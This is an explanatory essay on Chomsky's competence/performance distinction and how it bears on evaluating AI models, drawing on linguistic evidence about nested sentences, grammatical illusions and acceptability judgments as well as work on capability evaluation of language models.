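# Competence and Performance in AI Evaluation: Inferring What a Model Can Do from What It Does

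## What do competence and performance mean, and why do they matter for testing AI?

In linguistics, competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker actually says or understands on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) gave the terms their standard definitions, and researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed them. The distinction is useful to these researchers because a test records what a model did under certain conditions, but the people who read the result usually want to know what the model can do, including under conditions that nobody tried.

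An experiment in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) shows the gap between competence and performance. Jiang and Zhai gave models lists of statements about people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends, such as "Is Amy in front of Dan?" They then asked the same question with some statements reworded ("Bob is behind Amy") and the list reshuffled, which left the correct answer unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received about 1,800 such pairs, with lines of 4 to 1,024 people. It got only the second version right in 314 pairs and only the first right in 278. These differences nearly cancelled out, so its average accuracy was 70% on the first version and 72% on the second.

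The model may have given the wrong answer in those 314 pairs because it lacks the rule that lets a person order a line from pairwise comparisons. Its correct second answer would then be luck, since a guess is right half the time. Or it may have the rule, and something in the first version got in the way. Jiang and Zhai found one such obstacle in another model, GPT-4.1, which leaned towards answering "yes". When they used "left" and "right" in place of "in front" and "behind", it answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. Its accuracy was 70.9% on the original wording and 83.8% on the reworded one. A model with this bias will make errors whether or not it can put people in order.

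Correct answers are also ambiguous. The person at either end of a line appears in only one statement, so a model can find the statement about Amy, see that she is the one in front, and answer without working through the line. Jiang and Zhai accept that a model's failures do not identify a cause and that its successes do not prove it reconstructed the order.

The distinction between competence and performance matters most when someone acts on a test result. A business that rejects a model after one badly worded trial may lose a useful tool. A safety evaluator who takes a failure as proof that a model cannot help with something dangerous makes a worse mistake, because the next user may word the request differently and get that help.

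### From a question to a score

Several steps lie between a question and a score, and each can change the result. A language model is a program that computes probabilities for the next token in a text. Tokens are units of text, often words or pieces of words. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the most common design learns to predict the next word, wᵢ₊₁, from the preceding sequence w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ. At each step, the model therefore computes a conditional probability, P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ), for every token in its vocabulary.

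A prompt gives the model the question along with anything the tester adds, such as instructions, worked examples or a required answer format. A decoding method then turns the model's probabilities into text. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". The same model will return "yes" every time if the method always takes the most probable token, but will return "no" 40% of the time if the method samples in proportion to the probabilities.

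An evaluation is a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the model's responses. Jiang and Zhai used each provider's default sampling settings and, when calculating accuracy, counted any response without a valid yes or no as wrong. Both choices are reasonable, and both affect the reported accuracy. The wording, decoding method, answer format and token limit are among the background conditions of a test, meaning everything in it other than the model and the question. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompts and variation from run to run among the persistent problems in research on groups of AI agents.

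Most published scores come from benchmarks, standardized sets of such questions. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores are a very poor measure of competence that generalizes across tasks. It recommends studying deliberately difficult inputs and the internal workings of models instead. A reader can doubt its low estimate of the models of early 2025 and still accept that a score measures performance, from which competence has to be inferred.

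### Chomsky's distinction

Chomsky wrote that linguistic theory is concerned with an ideal speaker-listener who lives in a completely homogeneous speech community, knows its language perfectly, and is unaffected by "grammatically irrelevant conditions" when using it. These conditions include limits of memory, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and errors in applying what one knows. No such person exists. The ideal speaker is an idealization, which means that the theory deliberately leaves out some real influences so that another can be studied alone.

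Within that idealization, Chomsky defines competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, since natural speech, as he points out, contains many false starts, broken rules and changes of plan.

The simplest example is a slip of the tongue. A speaker says "The key to the cabinets are on the table", hears the mistake and corrects "are" to "is". The verb agreed with the nearest noun, "cabinets", instead of its subject, "key". A linguist who treated the first attempt as evidence of the speaker's grammar would have to write a rule that English verbs sometimes agree with the nearest noun. The correction suggests instead that the speaker knew the right rule throughout and briefly failed to apply it. The slip is therefore a matter of performance,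 and it doesn't change the linguist's description of what the speaker knows.

Competence is one of several causes of what people say, so linguists have to infer it from the combined effect of all of them. Chomsky says that a child learning the language faces the same task. The next section explains how linguists do this, using judgments about invented sentences as their main evidence.

Chomsky added two warnings because readers kept misunderstanding him. The first was that a grammar is "not a model for a speaker or a hearer". It describes what a speaker knows, and a theory of performance has to explain how people produce and interpret sentences. The second was that people follow grammatical rules they could never state, and what they report about their own knowledge may be wrong.

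### Knowledge and ability

Competence in this sense is knowledge, while in everyday English the word usually means the ability to do something well. Chomsky did not always separate the two in 1965, when he wrote that knowing a language involves an "implicit ability" to understand indefinitely many sentences. He later denied that linguistic knowledge is an ability, and the philosopher Anthony Kenny disagreed. Tsohatzidis (2020) reconstructs their exchange in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*.

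In 1980, Chomsky used a thought experiment to argue that knowledge and ability are different things. A person who knows English suffers a brain injury that leaves the language centres intact but prevents their use in speech, comprehension and even thought. The effects later recede, and the person can use English again without any new exposure to it. Chomsky holds that the person knew English all along, despite having no ability to use it during the injury.

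Kenny replied in 1984 that the patient kept the ability too, and lost only the power to exercise it. Chomsky answered in 1988 that this merely invents a second kind of ability with all the properties of knowledge. Tsohatzidis sides with Kenny, pointing out that a footballer cannot play while asleep, yet nobody thinks the skill vanishes every night and returns every morning without training. Common usage distinguishes having an ability from being able to exercise it at a given moment, so Chomsky's case does not show that knowledge and ability are different things.

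Tsohatzidis then argues that knowledge of a language cannot be independent of whether it shows in behaviour. He imagines a child who suffers the same kind of injury a few weeks after birth and dies at ten without ever having used a language. He says this child obviously knew no language. This argument is weaker than the one from sleep. A follower of Chomsky can answer that a child who never understood a word had no chance to acquire a language, which explains the missing knowledge without appeal to behaviour.

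When applied to an AI model, "competence" usually means what the model could do under suitable conditions. That is an ability, much like the one Kenny ascribed to the injured patient. This use extends Chomsky's term beyond his definition, so citing him does not justify it.

The distinction is harder to apply to a model than to the sleeping footballer. People have seen the footballer play, and everyone knows that waking restores the skill. With a model, nobody knows in advance which changes of conditions bring out an ability it already has and which give it a new one. Kenny's criterion was that the patient would use English again without going through any of the normal processes of acquiring it. Much of the later argument about what a model's capability is, and what further training does to it, depends on whether a model can meet a similar condition.

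AI researchers also extend the term in different ways. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of conceptual knowledge, counts a model's answers to explicit questions as performance and looks for competence in the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. This use of the term is closer to Chomsky's, because he wanted to describe a mental reality underlying behaviour.

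Jiang and Zhai define competence by behaviour. The model must answer correctly for every equivalent wording and every size of problem in the family. They cite Chomsky, but their standard is stricter than his, because a fluent speaker who makes slips would fail it while keeping complete competence in his sense. How to read the 314 pairs from GPT-5-mini also depends on the definition. On Jiang and Zhai's condition, one wrong answer in a pair is a violation. If competence is what a model could do under suitable conditions, the right answer in the same pair is some evidence of competence, though it is weak as long as guessing could explain it.

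Millière asks whether the distinction fits language models at all. Many human failures come from temporary factors, such as fatigue or distraction, that an experimenter can control. A poor decoding method or an unequal test may also lead researchers to underestimate a model, but he doesn't consider these problems quite equivalent to the human ones. He finds a closer parallel inside the network, where several circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) may compete to influence the output. A model could then contain the machinery for a correct answer and still give a wrong one because another circuit had more influence. Millière also warns against a double standard, since people tend to excuse human errors as lapses of performance but treat a model's errors as proof that it lacks competence. If the distinction applies to models too, their errors should be given the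 same allowance.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, draw another, similar-sounding distinction, between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, for instance by making a verb agree with its subject. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and some understanding of other people.

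Their reasons come from neuroscience. Certain areas of the human brain respond when people read or hear sentences, but not when the same people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some patients with global aphasia, which destroys almost all language, can still play chess and calculate. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that we can't infer good thinking from fluent language, or poor language from bad thinking.

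This division separates kinds of skill, whereas Chomsky's separates knowledge from its use. Mahowald and colleagues say in their glossary that they do not use "competence" in the classic sense, partly because competence and performance are often hard to separate in both people and models. Chomsky's distinction can still be applied to either kind of skill. Ordering a line of people takes reasoning, which is part of functional competence, and a wrong answer could reflect a missing skill or a failure to apply it. The same is true of a grammatical mistake. Mahowald and colleagues judged functional competence to be patchy in the models of early 2024. That judgment is now out of date, but their division of skills does not depend on it.

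### What critics think the idealization loses

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011), every linguist accepts some idealization, and the critics are almost always content to ignore sporadic errors such as slips of the tongue. They object to how much else was left out.

The anthropologist and linguist Dell Hymes thought that Chomsky had left out part of what speakers know. A person who produced only grammatical sentences, but had no idea when to speak, to whom, or how politely, would be a strange and rather helpless member of any community. Hymes kept the idea of competence but widened it, using the term communicative competence for the wider knowledge that such a person lacks. In *The Scope of Sociolinguistics*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, he says that "linguistic theory" of the normal sort is only a theory of grammar,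 not a theory of language. On his account, it leaves out social meaning, and with it the knowledge of which sentence suits which occasion.

Other sociolinguists criticize the idealization of a homogeneous speech community. Speech in real communities varies systematically, and William Labov's work in the 1960s examined how this variation follows social class. Some critics add that the idealization favours the speech of prestigious groups in practice, because linguists can dismiss the regular forms of other groups as faulty performance. Chomsky's definition doesn't require this, since an ideal speaker could just as well speak a low-prestige dialect. The complaint applies better to how linguists have chosen their evidence than to the definition.

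Usage-based linguists go further and question Chomsky's order of explanation, in which grammar comes first and use reflects it imperfectly. Joan Bybee and James McClelland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that people build up their mental representations of language from their experience of it, through general principles of cognition. On this view, grammar is a product of use, so linguists who set use aside discard what explains the grammar.

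Work on recorded speech gives the critics some support. Joan Bresnan and colleagues studied the choice between sentences like "John gave Mary a kiss" and "John gave a kiss to Mary". Linguists relying on intuition had sometimes called the second ungrammatical, but Bresnan and colleagues found many examples of that pattern on the web. They then built a statistical model of the choice from a three-million-word collection of telephone conversations, using factors such as the length of each phrase and whether the thing referred to had already been mentioned. The model correctly predicted the speaker's choice in 92% of cases that were not used to build it. This shows that much of what Chomsky's idealization sets aside is orderly enough to study in its own right, though it does not refute him, since he never claimed that performance was random.

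The two sides differ most sharply over memory. Chomsky treats its limits as external to language. His critics are reluctant to do so because every real speaker always has them. Sentences nested too deeply for anyone to follow have become the standard test case. Language models raise a similar problem. Jiang and Zhai lengthen their lines to 1,024 people, reasoning that the same ordering rule covers any number. One may reply that a system that loses track of a long line has a limited ability to order things, whatever rule it follows on short ones.

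Testers can sometimes raise the limit on a model's performance, which they can't do with a speaker's memory. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, answered 77.1% of the original questions correctly when it had to respond at once. At its highest reasoning setting, it generated about 2,000 tokens of intermediate work per question and answered 99.9% correctly. The gap between equivalent wordings returned when Jiang and Zhai used lines of 2,048 people, which they also presented somewhat differently. At the same setting, the model scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the equivalent one.

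## How do linguists infer knowledge from fallible behaviour?

Linguists infer what speakers know by working out which combination of knowledge and outside limits would produce the behaviour they observe. Slips of the tongue are easy to explain because speakers usually correct them, but sentences that almost no one can understand are much harder to explain. The standard example is centre-embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another.

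### Nested sentences and the limits of memory

In English, a relative clause can modify a noun, as "the cat killed" modifies "the rat" in "the rat the cat killed". The relative clause contains a noun of its own, which can take a relative clause in turn. A speaker who starts from "The rat ate the malt" can therefore keep adding levels:

- Depth 1: The rat the cat killed ate the malt.
- Depth 2: The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt.
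- Depth 3: The rat the cat the dog the boy owned chased killed ate the malt.

At depth n, a reader meets n + 1 subjects in a row, followed by n + 1 verbs that pair with them from the inside out. At depth 2, "chased" goes with the dog, "killed" with the cat and "ate" with the rat. The reader has to remember the rat and the cat, whose verbs have not appeared yet, while working out what the dog did.

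Most people easily read sentences with one embedded clause (depth 1) but get lost when another clause is embedded inside it (depth 2). Thomas, in a 1995 study of human readers quoted by Hardt (2025) in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, described one embedded clause as easy to understand and wrote that adding another "produces near incomprehensibility". Some readers turn a depth 2 sentence into a list of nouns and a list of verbs. According to Fodor (2013), in *Pronouncing and comprehending center-embedded sentences*, a common misreading of "The woman the man the girl loved met died" is that the woman, the man and the girl all loved, met and died.

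Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, argued that readers fail to understand deeply nested sentences because their memory is limited, not because the grammar excludes such sentences. They modelled a reader as a device that stores the rules of a grammar and has a fixed amount of working space in which to apply them. If the grammar lets phrases nest without limit inside phrases of the same type, with material on both sides, then provably no device with bounded memory can interpret every sentence as the grammar does. The device succeeds up to some depth of nesting, m, and fails beyond it. More working space raises m without changing the rules.

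Human memory is certainly bounded, and Miller and Chomsky predicted from that fact alone that no unaided reader could understand some nested sentences. They further assumed that memory is small, and so predicted trouble even with shallow nesting. They did not predict trouble with long sentences in general. "The dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt" describes the same events as the depth-2 sentence, but it is easy to understand because readers don't have to keep several unfinished clauses in mind.

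The failure alone cannot show whether a reader knows the full rules, since a reader who had learned rules only for shallow nesting would fail at the same depth. Miller and Chomsky compared two imaginary calculators, one with the rules of arithmetic but too little working space for large sums, and another with rules for small sums only. The two behave identically until someone gives them extra memory, which lets the first handle larger sums "without additional instruction" while the second needs redesigning. Miller and Chomsky took it as known that people given memory aids improve as the first calculator does, and concluded that only a model containing the full rules could explain this improvement.

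The philosopher John Tienson makes the same point in *Linguistic Competence* (1983), where he writes that buying a pencil does not increase a person's knowledge of arithmetic but does increase how much of that knowledge the person can use. Tienson also thinks that Chomsky was wrong to call competence an idealization. The ideal gas laws describe how a gas would behave under conditions that no real gas meets, whereas a theory of competence, on Tienson's account, describes processes that exist in each speaker and produce an understanding of each new sentence when the rest of the mind allows it. If he is right, linguists can look for signs of those processes in any task that uses them, even when the speakers are imperfect.

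In Miller and Chomsky's model, when the device finds a structure for a sentence, an observer can conclude that the stored grammar allows that structure. But the observer can't conclude anything about the grammar when the device finds no structure, because it sometimes fails even on sentences within its capacity.

### How deep do people really go?

Hardt quotes Chomsky and Miller as writing that the depth-2 sentence "is surely confusing and improbable but it is perfectly grammatical". Not all linguists agree. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, examined 119 real examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages, including English, Finnish and Latin. The greatest depth in writing was three, and Karlsson found almost no multiple nesting in speech. The pattern of the rat, the cat and the dog, in which each noun is the object of the next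 clause inwards, did not occur.

Karlsson calls these regularities "soft constraints". In his view, they contradict the common belief that grammar does not limit nesting, and they suggest that unlimited nesting of clauses is not central to language in use. He traces multiple nesting to the arrival of writing, especially to the elaborate prose of authors such as Aristotle and Cicero.

Rare use is hard to interpret, however, because Miller and Chomsky expected it too. They thought that people would not use sentences that are as hard to produce as they are to understand. Both sides therefore predict few deeply nested sentences. When the linguist Stephen Levinson cited Karlsson's figures, Legate, Pesetsky and Yang (2013) objected in *Recursive Misrepresentations* that a count means little until someone works out what count to expect.

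They pointed to a study by Markus Bader that supplies such an expectation for German. German writers can leave a relative clause in the middle of the sentence or move it to the end. When one relative clause contains another, the writer makes this choice twice. Suppose writers leave a clause in the middle 40% of the time and make each choice independently. They would leave both clauses in the middle 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the grammar banned double nesting, the actual figure would be well below 16%.

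Bader searched 92 million sentences and found 2,157 with two or more relative clauses. In 423 of them, the writer had nested one relative clause inside another that was itself nested. That is fewer than five per million sentences, which is close to the rate we would expect if writers decided separately whether to nest each clause. The result is good evidence against a grammatical limit at depth 1 in written German. It provides little evidence about depth 4, where examples would be too rare to count with or without a grammatical limit, and we cannot assume it holds for English, whose speakers handle nesting differently.

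### What exactly runs out?

Other things besides depth make nested sentences hard. Fodor observes that "The woman someone I love met died on a cruise ship in Maine" is easier than the version with three full nouns, though it is equally deep and much longer. doc.surf's *Center embedding*, an encyclopedia article, gives a similar example from Anne De Roeck and colleagues, whose reply to the theory that double nesting is never acceptable contained the words "example-sentences that people that you know produce are more likely to be accepted".

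Examples like these count against any theory that simply sets a maximum depth. Miller and Chomsky had suggested that a mental procedure for analysing sentences can interrupt itself only once. The psychologist Thomas Bever objected in 1970 that this limit was arbitrary, since nothing explained why one interruption should be fine and two should not. He attributed the difficulty to a conflict of roles instead. In the depth-2 sentence, the cat is the one that killed and also the one that the dog chased, so a reader has to treat the same noun as both a subject and an object. This conflict does not arise with only one level of nesting.

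Fodor offers a third explanation, based on rhythm. She thinks people impose spoken phrasing on a sentence even when they read silently. The natural phrasing of a short double-nested sentence puts the three nouns in one group and the three verbs in another, which doesn't match the grammatical structure. If a writer lengthens the first and last phrases, so that "the woman" becomes "the elderly Frenchwoman" and "died" becomes "died last year in Maine", the middle can form its own group and the sentence becomes easier. Many of these observations began as researchers' own impressions, though Fodor cites later experiments that support the effect of phrase length.

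In all three explanations, people know the rule for relative clauses but fail in using it. The explanations differ on which sentences should be hard, so experiments can tell them apart. A linguist who says only that "performance" is to blame doesn't predict which sentences should be hard.

### Sentences that seem fine and are not

Miller and Chomsky's device never accepts a string of words that its grammar rules out, but people sometimes do, so their acceptance of a sentence is fallible evidence too. One such string is "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack." The clinic hired the nurse and the patient met Jack, but "the nurse" has no verb. Adding "admitted" before "met" completes the sentence.

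In a questionnaire study published in 1999, Edward Gibson and James Thomas asked people to rate sentences like these. Readers found the incomplete sentences as acceptable as the complete ones. When Morten Christiansen ran a variant in which readers could not go back over the text, they preferred the incomplete sentences. Gibson and Thomas explained this missing-verb effect by memory. A reader who has met three subjects should expect three verbs, but forgets one of the expected verbs, usually the middle one. The incomplete sentence then seems complete, and the complete one seems to have an extra verb.

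*Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses* (Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth, 2016) tested this explanation by measuring how long people spent reading each word. Earlier experiments had shown that English speakers slow down on the complete sentences, as though those contained the mistake, while German speakers reading German slow down on the incomplete ones. Frank and colleagues found that 24 Dutch speakers reading Dutch behaved like the Germans, although the effect was small and statistically significant at only one word. When other groups of German and Dutch speakers read English sentences, both groups showed the illusion, as English speakers do.

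A fixed limit on memory should not depend on which language a person is reading, so Frank and colleagues proposed that readers rely on the statistical patterns of each language. Dutch and German put verbs at the end of subordinate clauses, so their readers are used to waiting for several verbs, while English readers seldom have to. Consistent with this account, the illusion was stronger in readers with more exposure to English, and a neural network trained on Dutch and English text predicted the difference between the languages. The comparison is imperfect because the Dutch sentences used a different type of relative clause from the English ones, but it does make memory capacity an unlikely explanation on its own.

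The result also makes competence harder to separate from performance. Fatigue has nothing to do with knowing English, but readers learn from the language itself what usually comes next in an English sentence. Usage-based linguists, who think that grammar develops from experience, have some reason to count that familiarity as part of what a speaker knows.

Illusions also occur in sentences without nesting. Most English speakers accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" as a normal sentence until someone asks what it means. Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues (2018), in *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion*, explain the problem by comparing it with "More people have been to Russia than elephants have." That sentence is odd but well formed, since it compares the number of people who have been there with the number of elephants who have. Replacing "elephants" with "I" leaves no second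 group to count.

In an earlier study by Fults and Phillips, people gave this type of sentence an average rating of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating fell to 2.92 when the sentence ended in "than I have been to Russia". The drop could mean the missing words help hide the fault, but repeating "been to Russia" is clumsy in any sentence and may have lowered the rating by itself.

Wellwood and colleagues ran two rating experiments to compare several explanations, and a third experiment in which people tried to recall the sentences word for word. The illusion was strongest when the first half of the sentence could be about the number of events. People can go to Russia many times, and "People have been to Russia more than I have" is an acceptable sentence about how often they go. Readers seem to begin with that meaning and fail to notice when the rest of the sentence no longer supports it.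 On this account, the illusion depends on knowledge of English, because readers who did not know how comparisons work would not form the meaning that misleads them.

### Judging a sentence is also a performance

These cases show why linguists separate grammaticality from acceptability. Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the speaker's grammar, and nobody observes it directly. Acceptability is how natural or well formed the sentence seems to someone. Linguists treat speakers' reports of this impression, called acceptability judgments, as evidence of grammaticality. The nested sentences are grammatical, on Miller and Chomsky's view, but unacceptable, while the sentence about Russia is ungrammatical but seems acceptable, at least at first.

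Linguists rely on speakers' judgments because recordings of natural speech leave too much out. Most possible sentences have never occurred, so a sentence's absence from a collection does not show that the grammar forbids it. Its presence is also weak evidence that the grammar allows it, since people make mistakes. Judgments let a linguist test a specific sentence. The usual method is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The sentences have the same length and nearly the same words, so a consistent preference for "is" probably comes from the rule of agreement.

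Not every linguist treats judgments as central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes researchers in Chomsky's tradition, who treat intuitions about sentences as the primary phenomena, from others who start with recorded utterances or the facts of social communication. This difference explains part of the quarrel between Karlsson, who describes what people write and say, and the grammarians, who describe what speakers would recognize as following the rules.

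In *The Empirical Base of Linguistics* (1996), the linguist Carson Schütze argued that speakers cannot report on grammaticality because they have no direct access to their grammar. A person who judges a sentence has to read it, work out its structure, look for a sensible meaning and turn the resulting impression into an answer. Memory and attention affect each of these steps, just as they affect ordinary speech, so a judgment is also a kind of performance. Schütze still wanted linguists to use judgments, but he wanted them to study how people arrive at them and to collect them as carefully as psychologists collect other data.

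The wording of the instructions can affect people's judgments. A participant who hears the word "grammatical" may start to apply rules from school, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition. This danger may be smaller than it seems. Wayne Cowart reported in *Experimental Syntax* (1997) that asking people to mark sentences as a teacher would, instead of giving their own reactions, hardly changed the pattern of results. A doubtful sentence also looks better after a run of bad ones than after good ones, so experimenters shuffle the order and mix in unrelated sentences.

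Linguists disagree more about the effects of repetition. In 2000, William Snyder found that people became more willing to accept certain odd questions, such as "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?", after seeing several of the same type. This could mean that the grammar had allowed these questions all along and that practice made them easier to process. Jon Sprouse failed to reproduce most of the effect in 2009. He suspected that Snyder's participants had seen more bad sentences than good ones and had begun to accept some of the bad ones to even out their answers. If so, the design of the experiment caused the change, which is then not evidence that the grammar allows these questions.

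Readers under time pressure often accept sentences like "The key to the cabinets were rusty", but they reject more of them when they have longer. When researchers ask a language model to judge sentences, its answers are a performance, so those answers may also fail to reflect what it knows.

### Are linguists' own judgments reliable?

For decades, the typical judgment in a linguistics paper came from its author, who might also have consulted a few colleagues. Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko criticized this practice in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research* (2010) and in a longer article in 2013. They objected that linguists consult too few people about too few sentences, and that these people often know which answer would support the theory.

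Gibson and Fedorenko supported the charge with published judgments that had failed when tested. One concerned awkward questions with two question words, such as "Peter tried to remember what who carried". Linguists had claimed that adding a third question word, as in "what who carried when", makes such sentences better, and had built theories on that claim. When Fedorenko and Gibson asked ordinary speakers to rate such sentences, they found no improvement.

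Such cases prove that errors happen but not that they are common, because the critics chose them for being wrong. In 2012, Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida set out to measure how common errors are. They tested all 469 testable judgments about American English in David Adger's widely used textbook *Core Syntax* on 440 people with no training in linguistics. Some participants rated sentences against a reference sentence, while others gave yes-or-no answers. At most 2% of the textbook's judgments, or about nine, failed to replicate.

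Textbook examples are a favourable test because they have usually survived years of scrutiny. In 2013, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida therefore turned to research articles. They randomly sampled about 150 contrasts between sentence types from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and tested them on 936 people, who rated sentences on a seven-point scale, compared them with a reference sentence, or chose the better sentence of a pair. The results agreed with the published judgments about 95% of the time, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points.

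These studies rebut the claim that informal judgments are generally worthless, at least for English. They offer less reassurance about a theory that rests on a single contrast. If one judgment in twenty is wrong, readers can't tell which one from the published paper, and the only way to find out is to run the test. Testing is now cheap enough that linguists have little excuse for not doing it.

Even perfect agreement among speakers would not show that a sentence is grammatical. The sentence about Russia fools linguists and non-linguists alike. A survey of a thousand people would reliably show that English speakers accept it, and a linguist who concluded that it was grammatical would be wrong. The studies by Sprouse and his colleagues measure reliability, meaning whether other people give the same answers under better conditions. They do not establish whether those answers reflect grammar,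 and surveying more people would not either.

### Can "performance error" excuse anything?

Because people's judgments can err in both directions, a grammarian can too easily explain away evidence against a theory. The grammarian can blame memory when people reject a sentence the theory allows, and call it an illusion when they accept one it forbids. If these explanations are always available, no judgment can count against the theory. Critics have accused linguists in Chomsky's tradition of protecting their grammars this way.

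Linguists sometimes reclassify a fact about competence as a fact about performance. Culicover (2013), in *English (Zero-)Relatives and the Competence-Performance Distinction*, looks at relative clauses without "that", as in "a book you should read". These sound wrong when something other than the subject comes first, as in "a book tomorrow you should read". Culicover argues that this is because such sentences are hard to process, not because they break a rule of grammar. He may be right, but someone with a weaker case could say the same about any sentence that people reject.

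A theorist cannot always blame memory when speakers reject a sentence that the theory allows. Suppose a theory implies that "The child seems sleeping" is good English. Speakers reject it, and a defender of the theory replies that their memory failed. But the sentence shows none of the usual signs of a memory problem. It has four words and no nesting, everyone understands it immediately, and people will still reject it after writing it down or thinking about it for an hour.

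The nested sentences do show such traces, and the comparison suggests four checks that a claimed performance error ought to pass:

1. Failure grows with load. People should do well when a task asks little of the factor that supposedly limits them, and worse as it asks for more.
2. Failure shrinks when something relieves the load. Paper, extra time or a less demanding version of the task should help, provided that the help does not teach people the very thing they are supposed to know already.
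3. An independent measurement identifies the limiting factor. Researchers should measure that factor by some means other than the failures it is meant to explain, and the measurement should predict who will fail and where.
4. Different tasks agree. Tasks that make different incidental demands should point to the same underlying knowledge.

Nested sentences pass Check 1, as long as load is measured in unfinished clauses rather than words. Readers manage one level of nesting, struggle with two, and have no trouble with a long sentence whose clauses follow one another. The pronoun examples complicate this because they are easier to read at the same depth. A defender of the memory explanation can plausibly reply that "I" takes less effort to remember than "the girl". But then load has to include more than depth, and the defender should say what else it includes before seeing the results.

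They also do fairly well on Check 2, since readers with a pencil can match each noun to its verb and arrive at the right meaning. But a clever person with a pencil can also solve puzzles in an invented code by following instructions that have nothing to do with the grammar of any language. The proviso about teaching therefore applies here. Success with a pencil is good evidence for Miller and Chomsky only if readers apply the rule they already use at depth 1, without anyone explaining how the deeper sentences work.

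The memory explanation does worst on check 3. When Bever called the limit an arbitrary stipulation, he was in effect objecting that Miller and Chomsky had inferred it from the sentences it was supposed to explain. Frank and colleagues later found that the missing-verb effect varies with the language, and that exposure to English, which they assessed separately, helped to predict its strength. These results support some kind of performance explanation, but not one that relies on memory capacity alone.

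They also asked a yes-or-no question after each sentence, which allows a small version of Check 4. Dutch speakers reading Dutch answered 79% correctly after complete double-nested sentences and 69% after incomplete ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. German speakers reading English answered 66% and 68% correctly. Like the reading times, these answers indicate that the missing verb disturbs readers in Dutch but that readers of English hardly notice it. Since guessing would give 50%, the scores in English also suggest that these readers often failed to understand either version.

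The checks also apply when people accept something they should reject. Treating people's acceptance of the sentence about Russia as a sign of their grammar fails Check 4, because the speakers who call it acceptable cannot say what it means. Check 2 applies to agreement errors like "The key to the cabinets were rusty", because readers accept them less often when they have more time. In both cases the linguist has a reason, independent of the theory under test, to discount the first reaction.

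The evidence on nesting supports a rule that allows nesting beyond depth 1, but it does not establish that the rule has no limit. Nobody has good data on whether readers with pencil and paper treat depth 6 as the same kind of English as depth 2, and a grammar with a maximum above three would fit both Karlsson's examples and Bader's counts. Miller and Chomsky's argument from memory aids does not rule out such a maximum. If people understand deeper sentences once they have paper, their rules cover deeper sentences than their unaided memory can handle, but a grammar with a high maximum would predict the same improvement up to that depth.

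## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it did not show?

Miller and Chomsky could say what a struggling reader knows because they had a grammar to refer to, but people who test AI models usually have only a score. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that reading a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators often leave this theory unstated. Harding and Sharadin (2024) set out such a theory in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, and later work on evaluation has taken it up, including *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

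Harding and Sharadin are concerned with general ability. Saying that a baseball player can hit a home run is different from saying that the player can hit one off the next pitch, and claims about what a model can do are usually of the general kind. Harding and Sharadin start with an obviously too simple protocol and repair its faults. An evaluator chooses a way of testing for an ability, writes one question, fixes the background conditions and runs the model. The evaluator then concludes that the model has the ability if it answers correctly and lacks it otherwise.

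### Reliable success under some conditions

Harding and Sharadin argue that a single success is weak evidence of a capability. They imagine a man called Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have guessed. An account of capability therefore needs to require reliability, so that the more consistently someone succeeds, the stronger the evidence that they have the ability.

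Their extreme case is UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM will begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right answer once in 50,000 tries on average, but nobody would say that it can add. How reliably a model must do something to count as capable of it depends on the ability. For example, evaluators may worry if a model produces hate speech in any situation.

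Asking more questions does not help if the test conditions are bad. Kevin may fail with fifty vases in a dark room and still be able to spot forgeries in good light. Harding and Sharadin therefore also require an account of capability to separate competence from performance, so that an ability can stay the same while the method of eliciting it changes. Worked examples in the prompt, a different sampling method or even a different way of splitting the text into tokens can raise a model's score without changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes.

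These two requirements lead to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which holds that a model is able to do something if and only if it reliably does it under some background conditions. They suggest that most machine learning researchers work with this idea. The analysis is also close to what AI researchers usually mean by competence. Harding and Sharadin think it is too permissive.

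### How to get 57 without adding

Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies "57". Another user tells the model to answer every question with a random number between 50 and 60, then asks for the same sum, and the model happens to reply "57". Both replies give the correct sum, but neither is evidence that the model can add.

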